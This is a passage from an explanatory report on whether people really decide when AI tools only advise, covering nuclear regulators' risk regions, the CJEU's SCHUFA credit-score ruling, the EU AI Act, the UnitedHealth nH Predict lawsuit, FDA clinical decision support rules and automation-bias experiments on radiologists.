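Nuclear regulators consider both how much an AI system does by itself and what happens if it fails. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out this approach in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The paper, which they say represents neither requirements nor guidance, sorts uses of AI into four regions.

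| | AI assists a person's decision | AI acts, with a person supervising or little human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region 1: may allow more flexible deployment | Region 2: less time for people to respond to a fault |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3: people can verify the output before acting on it, and need a robust process for doing so | Region 4: people may be unable to verify the output in time |

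Keeping AI in an advisory role moves a use from the right-hand column to the left, but a use in the bottom row stays there, much as important advice on loans stays in Tier 2 under the OCC's scheme. An AI that helps engineers maintain a reactor's safety systems is in Region 3 even if it can only print a report.

For Region 4, the regulators say that either the AI has to work properly or more robust systems have to compensate for its failures. They know of no way to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, so relying on the AI alone is difficult. If conventional systems keep the AI's outputs within a safe range, engineers may be able to trust the overall system without trusting the AI. If the outputs can't be kept within a safe range, another independent system has to manage the consequences, or the consequences have to be tolerable.

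Reactors already have a protection system that acts automatically, under rules people wrote in advance, when measurements such as temperature or pressure cross fixed limits. Nuclear engineers call the wider principle defence in depth, which means having several independent layers of protection so that the plant never relies on only one. Separating AI from the controls is one such layer.

The regulators do not rely on the operator as a safeguard. Someone who supervises a system that usually works well may stop monitoring it, and is then "no longer an effective backup".

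#### How maintenance advice can reach the reactor

The regulators give the example of an AI that analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends dropping some of the work. The turbine is not a safety system, and the AI controls nothing. But with less maintenance, the turbine may shut down unexpectedly more often, and each shutdown can cause the reactor to shut down too. This puts undue demand on the reactor's protection systems, which goes against a key safety principle for operators.

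This is a more serious problem for separation than a wrong dose. No message can pass between the AI and the protection system, yet the AI's advice still affects how often the protection system has to work. CISA and its partners use a similar case, an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, but the only risk they list is that staff might replace equipment too early. The model could also miss a failing part, which seems at least as important.

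Adelard puts maintenance predictions among the uses with minimal safety risk, provided the operator can demonstrate "non-interference" with the safety functions. Adelard wants both evidence that the AI has no network connection to those functions and confidence that its failures don't put undue stress on the safety system. It rates informative and advisory systems as low risk compared with those that act, but says they could still pose a high risk if they might mislead operators about critical decisions.

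#### Work since 2024

Newer work still emphasizes independent layers. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an OECD body, runs RegLab, a project in which regulators, operators and developers examine a hypothetical use of AI together. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reported in April that the project had published the results of its first cycle. That cycle examined an AI tool that monitors live plant data to detect anomalies but does not operate anything. According to the NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants concluded that an AI's ability to explain its output is not enough where safety implications are high, and that defence in depth remains "foundational".

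In May, ONR (2026) published findings from workshops on four industry examples and said the findings were not a formal regulatory position. ONR calls the UK's system "outcome-focused", so an operator could presumably justify AI in a control function with good enough evidence. Adelard advises against starting there, and recommends trying out assurance methods on systems with at most limited control before attempting full autonomy. It thinks the industry is still at an early stage of this work.

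The US position is also unsettled. An NRC working group has discussed nine options for developing guidance on AI, and in November 2026 the NRC's *Externally Focused* page still described the agency's regulatory approach as "evolving".

### Who answers for the dose

The sentence in the joint guidance that makes humans responsible for functional safety does not specify which humans. But the agencies advise plants to define the roles of data owners, developers and users in advance, partly to avoid confusion over responsibility after an incident. They also want logs to record the AI under its own identity, not a person's.

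At the waterworks, the control system's log would record that the operator entered 2.0 after the storm. The AI's log would record that the model recommended 2.0 from old readings. The operator would appear to have made the mistake alone if the AI's log were missing. An investigator who had both logs could ask who was responsible for cleaning the river sensor, and why the plant had no independent sensor at its outlet.

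In nuclear power, regulators require the licensed operator of a site to demonstrate that it controls the risks, including those from AI. The responsibility of individuals is less certain. The three regulators write that once a machine shares in the decisions, "the human may or may not be responsible for the behaviour of the machine", and that this could profoundly affect how reactor operators are licensed. An article in Nuclear Engineering International on gaps in the NRC's regulatory guides notes that companies may want AI to take over radiation safety work, but that the guides imply only certified professionals can carry out certain tasks.

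### Whether separation is a baseline here

Separation is closer to being a baseline standard in industrial control than in banking or electronic trading. The FSB and the OCC left the choice to each firm, but nine agencies have told industrial operators that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions and that AI should preferably have no standing access to the control network.

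The advice still falls short of a baseline because it is voluntary and accepts predictive models inside local controllers. The cyber security agencies and the nuclear regulators more consistently insist that something other than the AI should keep the plant safe when the AI fails. Keeping the AI outside the execution perimeter is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet that expectation.

Guidance for industrial control systems probably differs from guidance for finance largely because errors can physically harm people. A bank can sometimes recover a payment, and a broker can sell shares bought by mistake, but a waterworks cannot take back unsafe water once people have drunk it. Keeping AI separate is also easier where a plant has already isolated its control network for other reasons.

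Whether a person can enter each change by hand also depends on speed. The waterworks might change its chlorine dose a few times a day, and typing in the number takes an operator a minute or two. A trading firm that asked people to type in its orders would have to give up most of its business. Conventional controllers have long run the industrial processes that are too fast for a person, and the agencies warn that AI may not meet those processes' strict timing requirements. Operators therefore have a reason to keep AI out of the fast processes and have time to put a person between the AI and the slow ones.

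The nuclear operators' duty to demonstrate that they control their risks comes closest to a binding rule. It applies to any technology, but it is hard to meet with an AI in a safety role while nobody can quantify how often the AI will fail. Of these documents, only the joint guidance applies to a waterworks, which could connect a model directly to its pumps without breaching that guidance.

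## Courts on tools said only to advise: the SCHUFA and UnitedHealth cases

The guidance on industrial control left open which people are responsible for safety. Courts have to be more specific, because a particular person is asking for a remedy. In two cases, the company behind an automated tool argued that the tool had not decided anything. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in 2023, in a case about credit scores. A US court has yet to rule on it in a case about nursing care for elderly patients.

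### A credit score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells banks a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer whose credit application had failed because of a SCHUFA score asked for information about the score's logic and for data to be erased. The CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) explains that the data protection commissioner refused to act against SCHUFA. The consumer challenged that refusal in court, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

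SCHUFA was well outside the systems that execute. It was a separate company from the bank, and only the bank could grant or refuse the loan. Few firms could separate an AI system from their own operations so completely.

The answer depended on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that meets three conditions:

1. There is a decision about the person.
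2. The decision is based solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone.
3. The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

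SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because any harm to the applicant came from the lender's independent choice. The CJEU disagreed, National Law Review reports, holding in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person.

According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the first condition was the difficult one, since SCHUFA plainly produced its scores automatically. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of lenders refusing loans "in almost all cases" when a score was insufficient, and did not examine any loan files itself. Its ruling establishes the legal consequences if lenders behave this way, but isn't independent evidence of how often they do.

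#### The gap in protection

The CJEU was also concerned about what would happen to applicants if SCHUFA were right. Suppose a bank requires a score of 80, and an employee sees a score of 62 and refuses the loan (the numbers are invented). On SCHUFA's reading of the law:

1. The bank's refusal is not solely automated, because an employee made it, so Article 22 does not apply to the bank.
2. SCHUFA only prepared the refusal, so Article 22 does not apply to SCHUFA.
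3. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but no such decision exists, so neither company owes the applicant that information.
4. Even if the bank wanted to explain the 62, it probably couldn't, because SCHUFA did the calculation.

If the credit score had counted only as advice, both SCHUFA and the lender would have avoided Article 22 of the GDPR because one employee had looked at the score. Treating the score itself as the decision lets the applicant ask SCHUFA to explain it.

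Ruth Boardman of the law firm Bird & Bird points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the credit agency and not only on the lender. This fits Hsu's principle that responsibility should go with capability, since only the agency can explain or correct its formula.

But the agency's duties now depend partly on what its customers do. Suppose two banks buy the same scores. The first refuses 99 of every 100 applicants whose score is too low. At the second, loan officers read such applicants' payslips and lend to 30 of every 100. SCHUFA has probably made automated decisions about the first bank's applicants but may not have made any about the second's, although it did the same work for both. It would need the banks' records to find out.

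The ruling does not ban credit scoring. The CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contains a valid exception, as Michalsons notes. But the reasoning can apply well beyond credit. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies to AI systems that do preparatory work for decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. An AI that ranks 400 job applicants could be making the decision about most of them if the recruiter reads only the top 20 applications.

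### The EU AI Act's exemption for preparatory tools

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems and lists the uses that count, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and meets at least one of four conditions. The examples below are illustrations, not official classifications.

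| Condition | Possible example in a loan office |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | It sorts incoming files into payslips and bank statements |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | It corrects the grammar in a decision that an officer has written |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed assessment without proper human review | It flags a completed decision that differs from similar ones, so that a manager can look again |
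| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | It translates an applicant's foreign documents |

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Credit scoring is profiling, so a provider cannot claim the exemption by arguing that its score only prepares a bank's decision. The AI Act is stricter here than the SCHUFA ruling, because the system is high-risk however much weight the bank gives the score.

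For tools that don't profile anyone, the exemption depends heavily on what the provider intends the system to do, whereas the CJEU looked at what lenders did with the score. Intended and actual use can differ, as with the research summaries that loan officers began using to refuse restaurant loans. The provider also first assesses whether the exemption applies, and must document that assessment before putting the system on the market. The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed the deadline.

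Article 14 covers human oversight of systems that are high-risk. The provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or an expected rate of disagreement. A loan officer could therefore have every ability on the list and still approve whatever the system recommends. A regulator or court would have to judge whether such oversight is "effective", as Article 14 requires.

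Article 86 deals with part of the gap that worried the CJEU. Someone significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. They do not have to show that a machine decided alone.

None of these duties will apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027, under an amendment that took effect in July 2026.

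### How UnitedHealth used nH Predict

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Many members get their benefits through Medicare Advantage plans, run by private insurers such as UnitedHealth. UnitedHealth manages care after a hospital stay through a subsidiary, naviHealth, which has a prediction tool called nH Predict.

Gene Lokken, aged 91, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. His estate and other members sued in November 2023, seeking to represent everyone in the same position. UnitedHealth accepts that it denied him coverage but says the tool did not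 make the decision.

The company has held this position since the suit began. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) quotes the company's 2023 statement that the tool is "used as a guide" to help inform providers and families about the care a patient may need. The table compares the plaintiffs' allegations with UnitedHealth's account in its court filings. The court has not yet decided whose account is right on any point.

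| Question | Plaintiffs' allegation | UnitedHealth's account |
|---|---|---|
| What does the tool do? | Compares a patient with similar patients and sets how much care the insurer will cover | Estimates the length of stay, therapy and support a patient may need, so that staff can plan |
| Who refuses coverage? | The tool, in place of physicians | Only physicians, without relying on the tool |
| Can staff depart from it? | They risk dismissal if they do | Staff set review dates using their own clinical judgement |
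| How often are refusals wrong? | Patients win more than 90 per cent of appeals | Denies the allegation |
| Do appeals work? | The insurer issues a new refusal after a patient wins | Denies the allegation |

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), with sworn statements from two naviHealth managers, describes the process for a patient already in a skilled nursing facility:

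1. **Prediction.** nH Predict estimates the patient's length of stay, among other things.
2. **Scheduling.** A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the estimate to help choose the date for a coverage review.
3. **Review.** On that date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more care or refers the case to a physician. The coordinator cannot refuse coverage.
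4. **Decision.** A physician, whom naviHealth calls a medical director, reviews the patient's information and decides whether coverage should end.

If this account is accurate, naviHealth has a form of human release in which a nurse can approve more care but only a physician can end it. This is sensible because a wrong refusal usually harms the patient more than a wrong approval.

The tool could still affect who loses coverage, because it helps determine when the reviews happen. Suppose two patients each need 24 days of care, and nH Predict estimates 14 days for the first and 24 for the second. The coordinator reviews the first patient on days 14, 17, 20 and 23, and the second only on day 24. A physician who never sees the estimate makes every decision, and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly ending coverage at each early review. The first patient then has about a 19 per cent chance of losing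 coverage too soon, while the second has none.

These numbers are invented. UnitedHealth says coordinators are ultimately responsible for the schedule and that its periodic reviews are consistent with those Medicare law requires. The second patient would therefore probably face some earlier reviews too. The example shows why a physician's signature on each refusal would not fully settle whether the tool influenced the outcome.

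### What the Minnesota court has allowed

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota let two of the plaintiffs' seven claims proceed (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). Judges must assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so he did not decide whether the tool had denied anyone care.

The surviving claims are for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told members in its coverage documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. The court can decide these claims by comparing what the company wrote with what it did.

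Tunheim dismissed the other five claims, including bad faith by an insurer and violations of state insurance and competition laws. To decide them, the court would have had to judge whether UnitedHealth's coverage decisions, or the way it made them, were reasonable. Federal Medicare rules already govern those matters, and for Medicare Advantage plans they displace most state law on the same subject.

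Patients must normally complete a four-level appeals process before they can sue over a coverage dispute, and none of the plaintiffs had finished it. Tunheim waived the requirement, partly because the plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth kept issuing new refusals and paid the few claims that got close to the end, which would make it almost impossible for anyone to complete the process.

UnitedHealth therefore has to answer in court for how it used the tool largely because of a sentence in its own documents. Chipman and Graham (2026), lawyers who advise insurers, recommend in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that insurers make sure their procedures match any promise that clinicians will be involved. An insurer could also remove the mismatch by dropping the promise, but its members would be no better off.

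#### The latest stage

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May 2026, sets a date of about 6 December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. It gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, the court's permission to sue on behalf of all affected members. These dates may move, because the court extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts on 1 September and asked both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines, according to its *Minute Entry* (2026).

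At the same hearing, the court let UnitedHealth add the filed rate doctrine as a defence, as the company had requested in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026). The doctrine generally prevents courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has approved. In the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs had objected that the request came more than a year late. If the defence succeeds, it could limit what UnitedHealth pays without settling whether the tool decided anything.

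UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, again denies the main allegations. The suit names three UnitedHealth companies and fifty unidentified defendants, but no individual physician or coordinator.

Other insurers face similar cases. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Humana, which also used nH Predict, is defending a suit on nearly identical facts. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that members of Cigna's plans are suing over a different automated tool and asked a California court on 30 October to certify a class of 3 million people.

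### Rules that a clinician must decide

Federal rules already require Medicare Advantage insurers to involve a clinician, whatever they promise in their contracts. Under 42 CFR 422.566, a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review a request before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Under 42 CFR 422.101, the insurer must consider the individual's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes.

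In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained how these rules apply to algorithms. An insurer may use a tool to help predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but it may not end the care because of that prediction alone. It has to assess the patient's condition.

The federal rules on clinicians are closer to the central question in the Lokken case than anything in UnitedHealth's coverage documents. But federal rules displaced the state-law claims that would have tested whether UnitedHealth's methods were reasonable. When UnitedHealth asked for clarification in 2025, Tunheim confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the coverage documents. The rules have therefore narrowed the patients' case in court, and enforcement is left mainly to CMS and the Medicare appeals process.

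Some states have gone further for other kinds of health insurance. A California law in force since January 2025 bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, which only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may determine. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

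The Arizona wording is stricter, because a physician who approves whatever a tool recommends has reviewed the case without using independent judgement. But by Tunheim's reasoning, neither law is likely to protect members of Medicare Advantage plans.

### Evidence that a person really decided

In the SCHUFA case, a bank employee refused the consumer's loan, and UnitedHealth says a physician signed every refusal of care. It is harder to say what would show that these people used their own judgement than to identify them.

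UnitedHealth wanted to limit the evidence it had to hand over. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on the plaintiffs' requests for evidence in *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). She left open whether the tool made coverage decisions, but her order shows the kinds of evidence a court may consider relevant.

#### How often people depart from the tool

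The SCHUFA ruling relied on the fact that lenders refused almost everyone with an insufficient score. Refusals of people with good scores and loans to people with bad scores need separate counts. A bank might often refuse people with good scores, perhaps because they have just lost their jobs, but never lend to anyone with a bad score. A combined count would make the bank look independent of the scores, even though a person with a bad score would have no chance of a loan.

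For UnitedHealth, the comparison would be between the predicted length of stay and the date coverage ended. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the days the tool projected. If the target applied to each patient, a 20-day estimate would leave less than five hours' leeway. If it applied to an average, a coordinator with 100 patients, each with a 20-day estimate, would have 20 spare days in total. Two patients who each needed ten extra days would use these up, and any further extension would then require another patient to leave early. Even a target based on an average would put pressure on the coordinator, although she could depart from the estimate in any single case.

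HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that the plaintiffs' 90 per cent figure is the share of *appealed* refusals that were reversed, and that according to the complaint only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the figure doesn't cover the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make refusals look worse than they are. But the plaintiffs argue that many patients are too ill to appeal, or lack the knowledge or money.

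The newsletter also cites federal investigators' finding that patients won about 95 per cent of appeals over skilled nursing stays in general, and 97 per cent where naviHealth had processed the request. Both rates are worrying for the whole industry, but the difference is too small for us to learn much from it about nH Predict. A high reversal rate also can't show who decided, because a physician working alone can make bad decisions too.

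#### Time per case

The plaintiffs in the Cigna case allege that doctors refused claims in batches at a rate of about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. If that is true, the doctors did not have time to read the patients' histories and clinical notes, whatever authority they had.

By UnitedHealth's figures, naviHealth employs about 1,500 coordinators for patients already in care and the equivalent of 122 full-time medical directors. If each coordinator referred one case a day, each director would get about 12 and have roughly 39 minutes for each in an eight-hour day. With four referrals per coordinator, that would fall to under ten minutes. The directors also review requests made before admission, so they would have even less time for each referral. The actual number of referrals is not public, but the company's records should contain it.

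A short review is stronger evidence that the reviewer relied on the tool than a long review is that they judged the file themselves. Nobody can judge a medical file in a second, but experiments on reliance have found that someone can spend half an hour on one and still follow the tool.

#### Authority to disagree, and penalties for doing so

Coordinators at naviHealth are officially allowed to approve more care than the tool predicts. The plaintiffs allege that they risked dismissal for doing so, which would make them less free to use that discretion.

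Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. UnitedHealth had offered records only for the medical directors involved in skilled nursing claims. Including coordinators makes sense even if physicians make every refusal, because coordinators decide which cases the physicians see. If coordinators were pressured into sending more cases, even an independent physician could end up refusing more care.

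#### What changed when the tool arrived or left

Elkins also allowed evidence from before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict, so the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after. She cited a Senate investigation, which reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase suggests that the tool led to more refusals, but UnitedHealth began using the company and the tool at the same time, and naviHealth might have refused more care even without the software.

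UnitedHealth says naviHealth has never used nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term hospitals, so refusals there could also help separate the tool's effect from that of naviHealth's general approach. If refusals rose just as much at these facilities after 2019, the general approach would be the more likely cause. Elkins did not require UnitedHealth to produce documents about its policies there, because the plaintiffs had offered no evidence that they were relevant.

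UnitedHealth also says that in May 2023 coordinators stopped using nH Predict for requests made before admission. If refusals of those requests fell soon afterwards, while naviHealth and the types of patient stayed much the same, that would suggest the tool had affected decisions. If refusals did not change, that would support the company's account for that type of request. It would be weaker evidence about patients already in care, for whom coordinators still use the estimates to plan reviews.

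#### The tool's purpose and its code

The plaintiffs will also receive documents on the tool's development goals, including whether naviHealth designed it to replace physicians' decisions. Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce material on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool, and on any savings the company expected on post-hospital care when it bought naviHealth. A large projected saving from shorter stays would give the company a reason to want staff to follow the tool, though it would not prove that the tool made decisions.

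She refused the plaintiffs' request for the source code, the underlying data and the medical guidelines behind the tool. This was reasonable given the question in Lokken, because knowing how nH Predict produced the 17-day figure does not show whether a physician relied on it. In SCHUFA, the consumer wanted to know why the score was low, which evidence about the lender's staff could not have explained.

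## Clinical software exempt because a doctor decides, and experiments on doctors given wrong advice

The courts in the SCHUFA and UnitedHealth cases had to consider, after the event, whether a person had really made the decision. Under US medical device law, a similar question arises before a product goes on sale. Software that advises doctors can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other things, its maker intends doctors to be able to check the reasons for the advice and not to rely mainly on it. The exemption makes sense only if doctors catch bad advice reasonably often. Researchers have tested this, partly by giving doctors wrong advice on purpose.

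### The four criteria

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including some software. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took several kinds of software out of the legal definition of a device. One kind is clinical decision support, which helps professionals to prevent, diagnose or treat disease. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by FDA staff, list four criteria, and the software has to meet all of them:

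1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test on a sample such as blood, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. The maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
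4. The maker intends it to let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The first two criteria concern data. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device.

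Under the third criterion, the software may only give advice, and only to professionals. If it gives the same advice directly to patients, it counts as a device.

The fourth criterion goes well beyond architectural separation. The FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language what patient information the software needs, how the developers built and tested the algorithm, and what data they used. The software should also show what is missing or unexpected in the patient's data. Suppose it recommends a drug that is safe only for people with healthy kidneys, and shows that the patient's last kidney test was eight months ago. The doctor then has more reason to order a new test before prescribing than if the screen showed only the drug's name.

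Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, therefore remains a regulated device even if it can only notify a doctor.

All four criteria depend on what the maker intends. A product could meet them even if busy doctors never open the explanation. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, which would help, but the criteria do not require evidence of how often doctors disagree with the software once it is in use. The EU AI Act's exemption for preparatory tools has the same weakness.

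### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA has issued nonbinding guidance on how it interprets the criteria. It published a final version in September 2022, replaced it with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) on 6 January 2026, and reissued the new version on 29 January.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA cited automation bias as a reason to keep regulating software that gives a single answer. It thought a doctor was more likely to accept a single output as correct than to weigh it against other information, according to *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, a transcript of the guidance by the consultancy Innolitics. The FDA treated a risk score for a specific disease the same way.

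Industry lawyers objected. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) argued that Congress could not have considered automation bias disqualifying, because all decision support involves automation. That argument is reasonable for the third criterion but weaker for the fourth, since automation bias is one of the main reasons a doctor might rely primarily on the software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the critics included the senator who now chairs the health committee. The CDS Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to withdraw the guidance. The FDA refused in January 2025 but loosened some of the same positions a year later, according to Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things New FDA Updates Flip Expectations for the Med Tech Industry*.

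The table compares the two versions, using that transcript and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

| Subject | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single specific recommendation | Fails the third criterion, so the software is a device | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
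| A risk score for a specific disease | Fails the third criterion | Appears among the examples where the FDA does not intend to enforce |
| Urgent decisions | Fail the third and fourth criteria | Fail the fourth, and the FDA's examples still mention both |
| Automation bias | Discussed mainly under the third criterion | Discussed under the fourth, without the passage on single answers |
| Explanation of the algorithm | Summary of its logic or methods | Summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user |

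In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. They also note that the FDA could withdraw its leniency, because single answers still fail the third criterion. They welcome much of the new version but ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores and likely diagnoses can harm patients if nobody has validated them properly.

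The new line depends on small differences between products:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce | The FDA continues to regulate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours | Urgent |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms and treatment history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Analyses a signal |
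| Suggests a care pathway for chronic back pain | Suggests one for back pain after an accident | Urgent |
| Drafts a summary and diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Also analyses the scan itself | Analyses an image |

Every product in this table only gives advice, so the FDA distinguishes them by the data they use and by how much time the doctor has.

The leniency for single answers applies if only one option is clinically appropriate, but the maker has to build that judgement into the software before the patient arrives. Suppose the software recommends the standard antibiotic for an infection, but the patient has an allergy that is missing from the record. A list of three drugs might prompt the doctor to ask what would rule each one out, whereas with a single drug she has to think of the alternatives herself.

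#### Advice from generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the discussion paper as neither draft nor final guidance and says it proposes no policy change. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the paper would rank each function by what it does and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output.

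Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists the four positions on the first scale. Two are for AI that informs and two for AI that acts:

- information that does not direct anyone, such as a heart risk score
- information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care
- action under a professional's supervision
- fully autonomous action.

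On the second scale, advice can rank as high risk even though the AI does nothing itself. The FDA paper's examples include telling someone whether to go to hospital with chest pain or how to adjust their insulin, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make the advice less directive. Advice to patients may also rank higher than the same advice to doctors, because patients cannot check it. Innolitics sells regulatory advice to device makers and wants lighter testing before sale, but its description of the scales matches the other accounts.

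The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments and a wide variety of advice.

### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of automation bias among doctors. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale from clearly benign to probably malignant. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated the product.

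The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the readers' confidence. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the two sets of images were about equally hard, a radiologist who ignored the suggestions would have scored about the same in both columns. Even the very experienced group rated fewer than half the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists could see the mammogram and were trained to judge it, so they were better equipped to check a suggestion than the finance officer with 300 payments to approve.

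The experiment is evidence about how doctors review advice, which the exemption depends on, but not about exempt products. Software that rates mammograms analyses an image, so it fails the FDA's first criterion and remains a regulated device. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have done alone. Nearly a third of the suggestions after the first 10 were wrong, far more than a hospital would knowingly accept.

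*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. They were looking for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery, and on some scans the AI marked one that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with the false mark. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. It stayed at 19 for the very experienced readers, so there is no sign that the AI misled them.

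Thirty readings per group is a small sample. A false mark may also be easier to dismiss than a wrong rating, because the reader can look at the marked spot and see an ordinary artery. Still, both studies found that experience helps, though they differ on whether it is enough.

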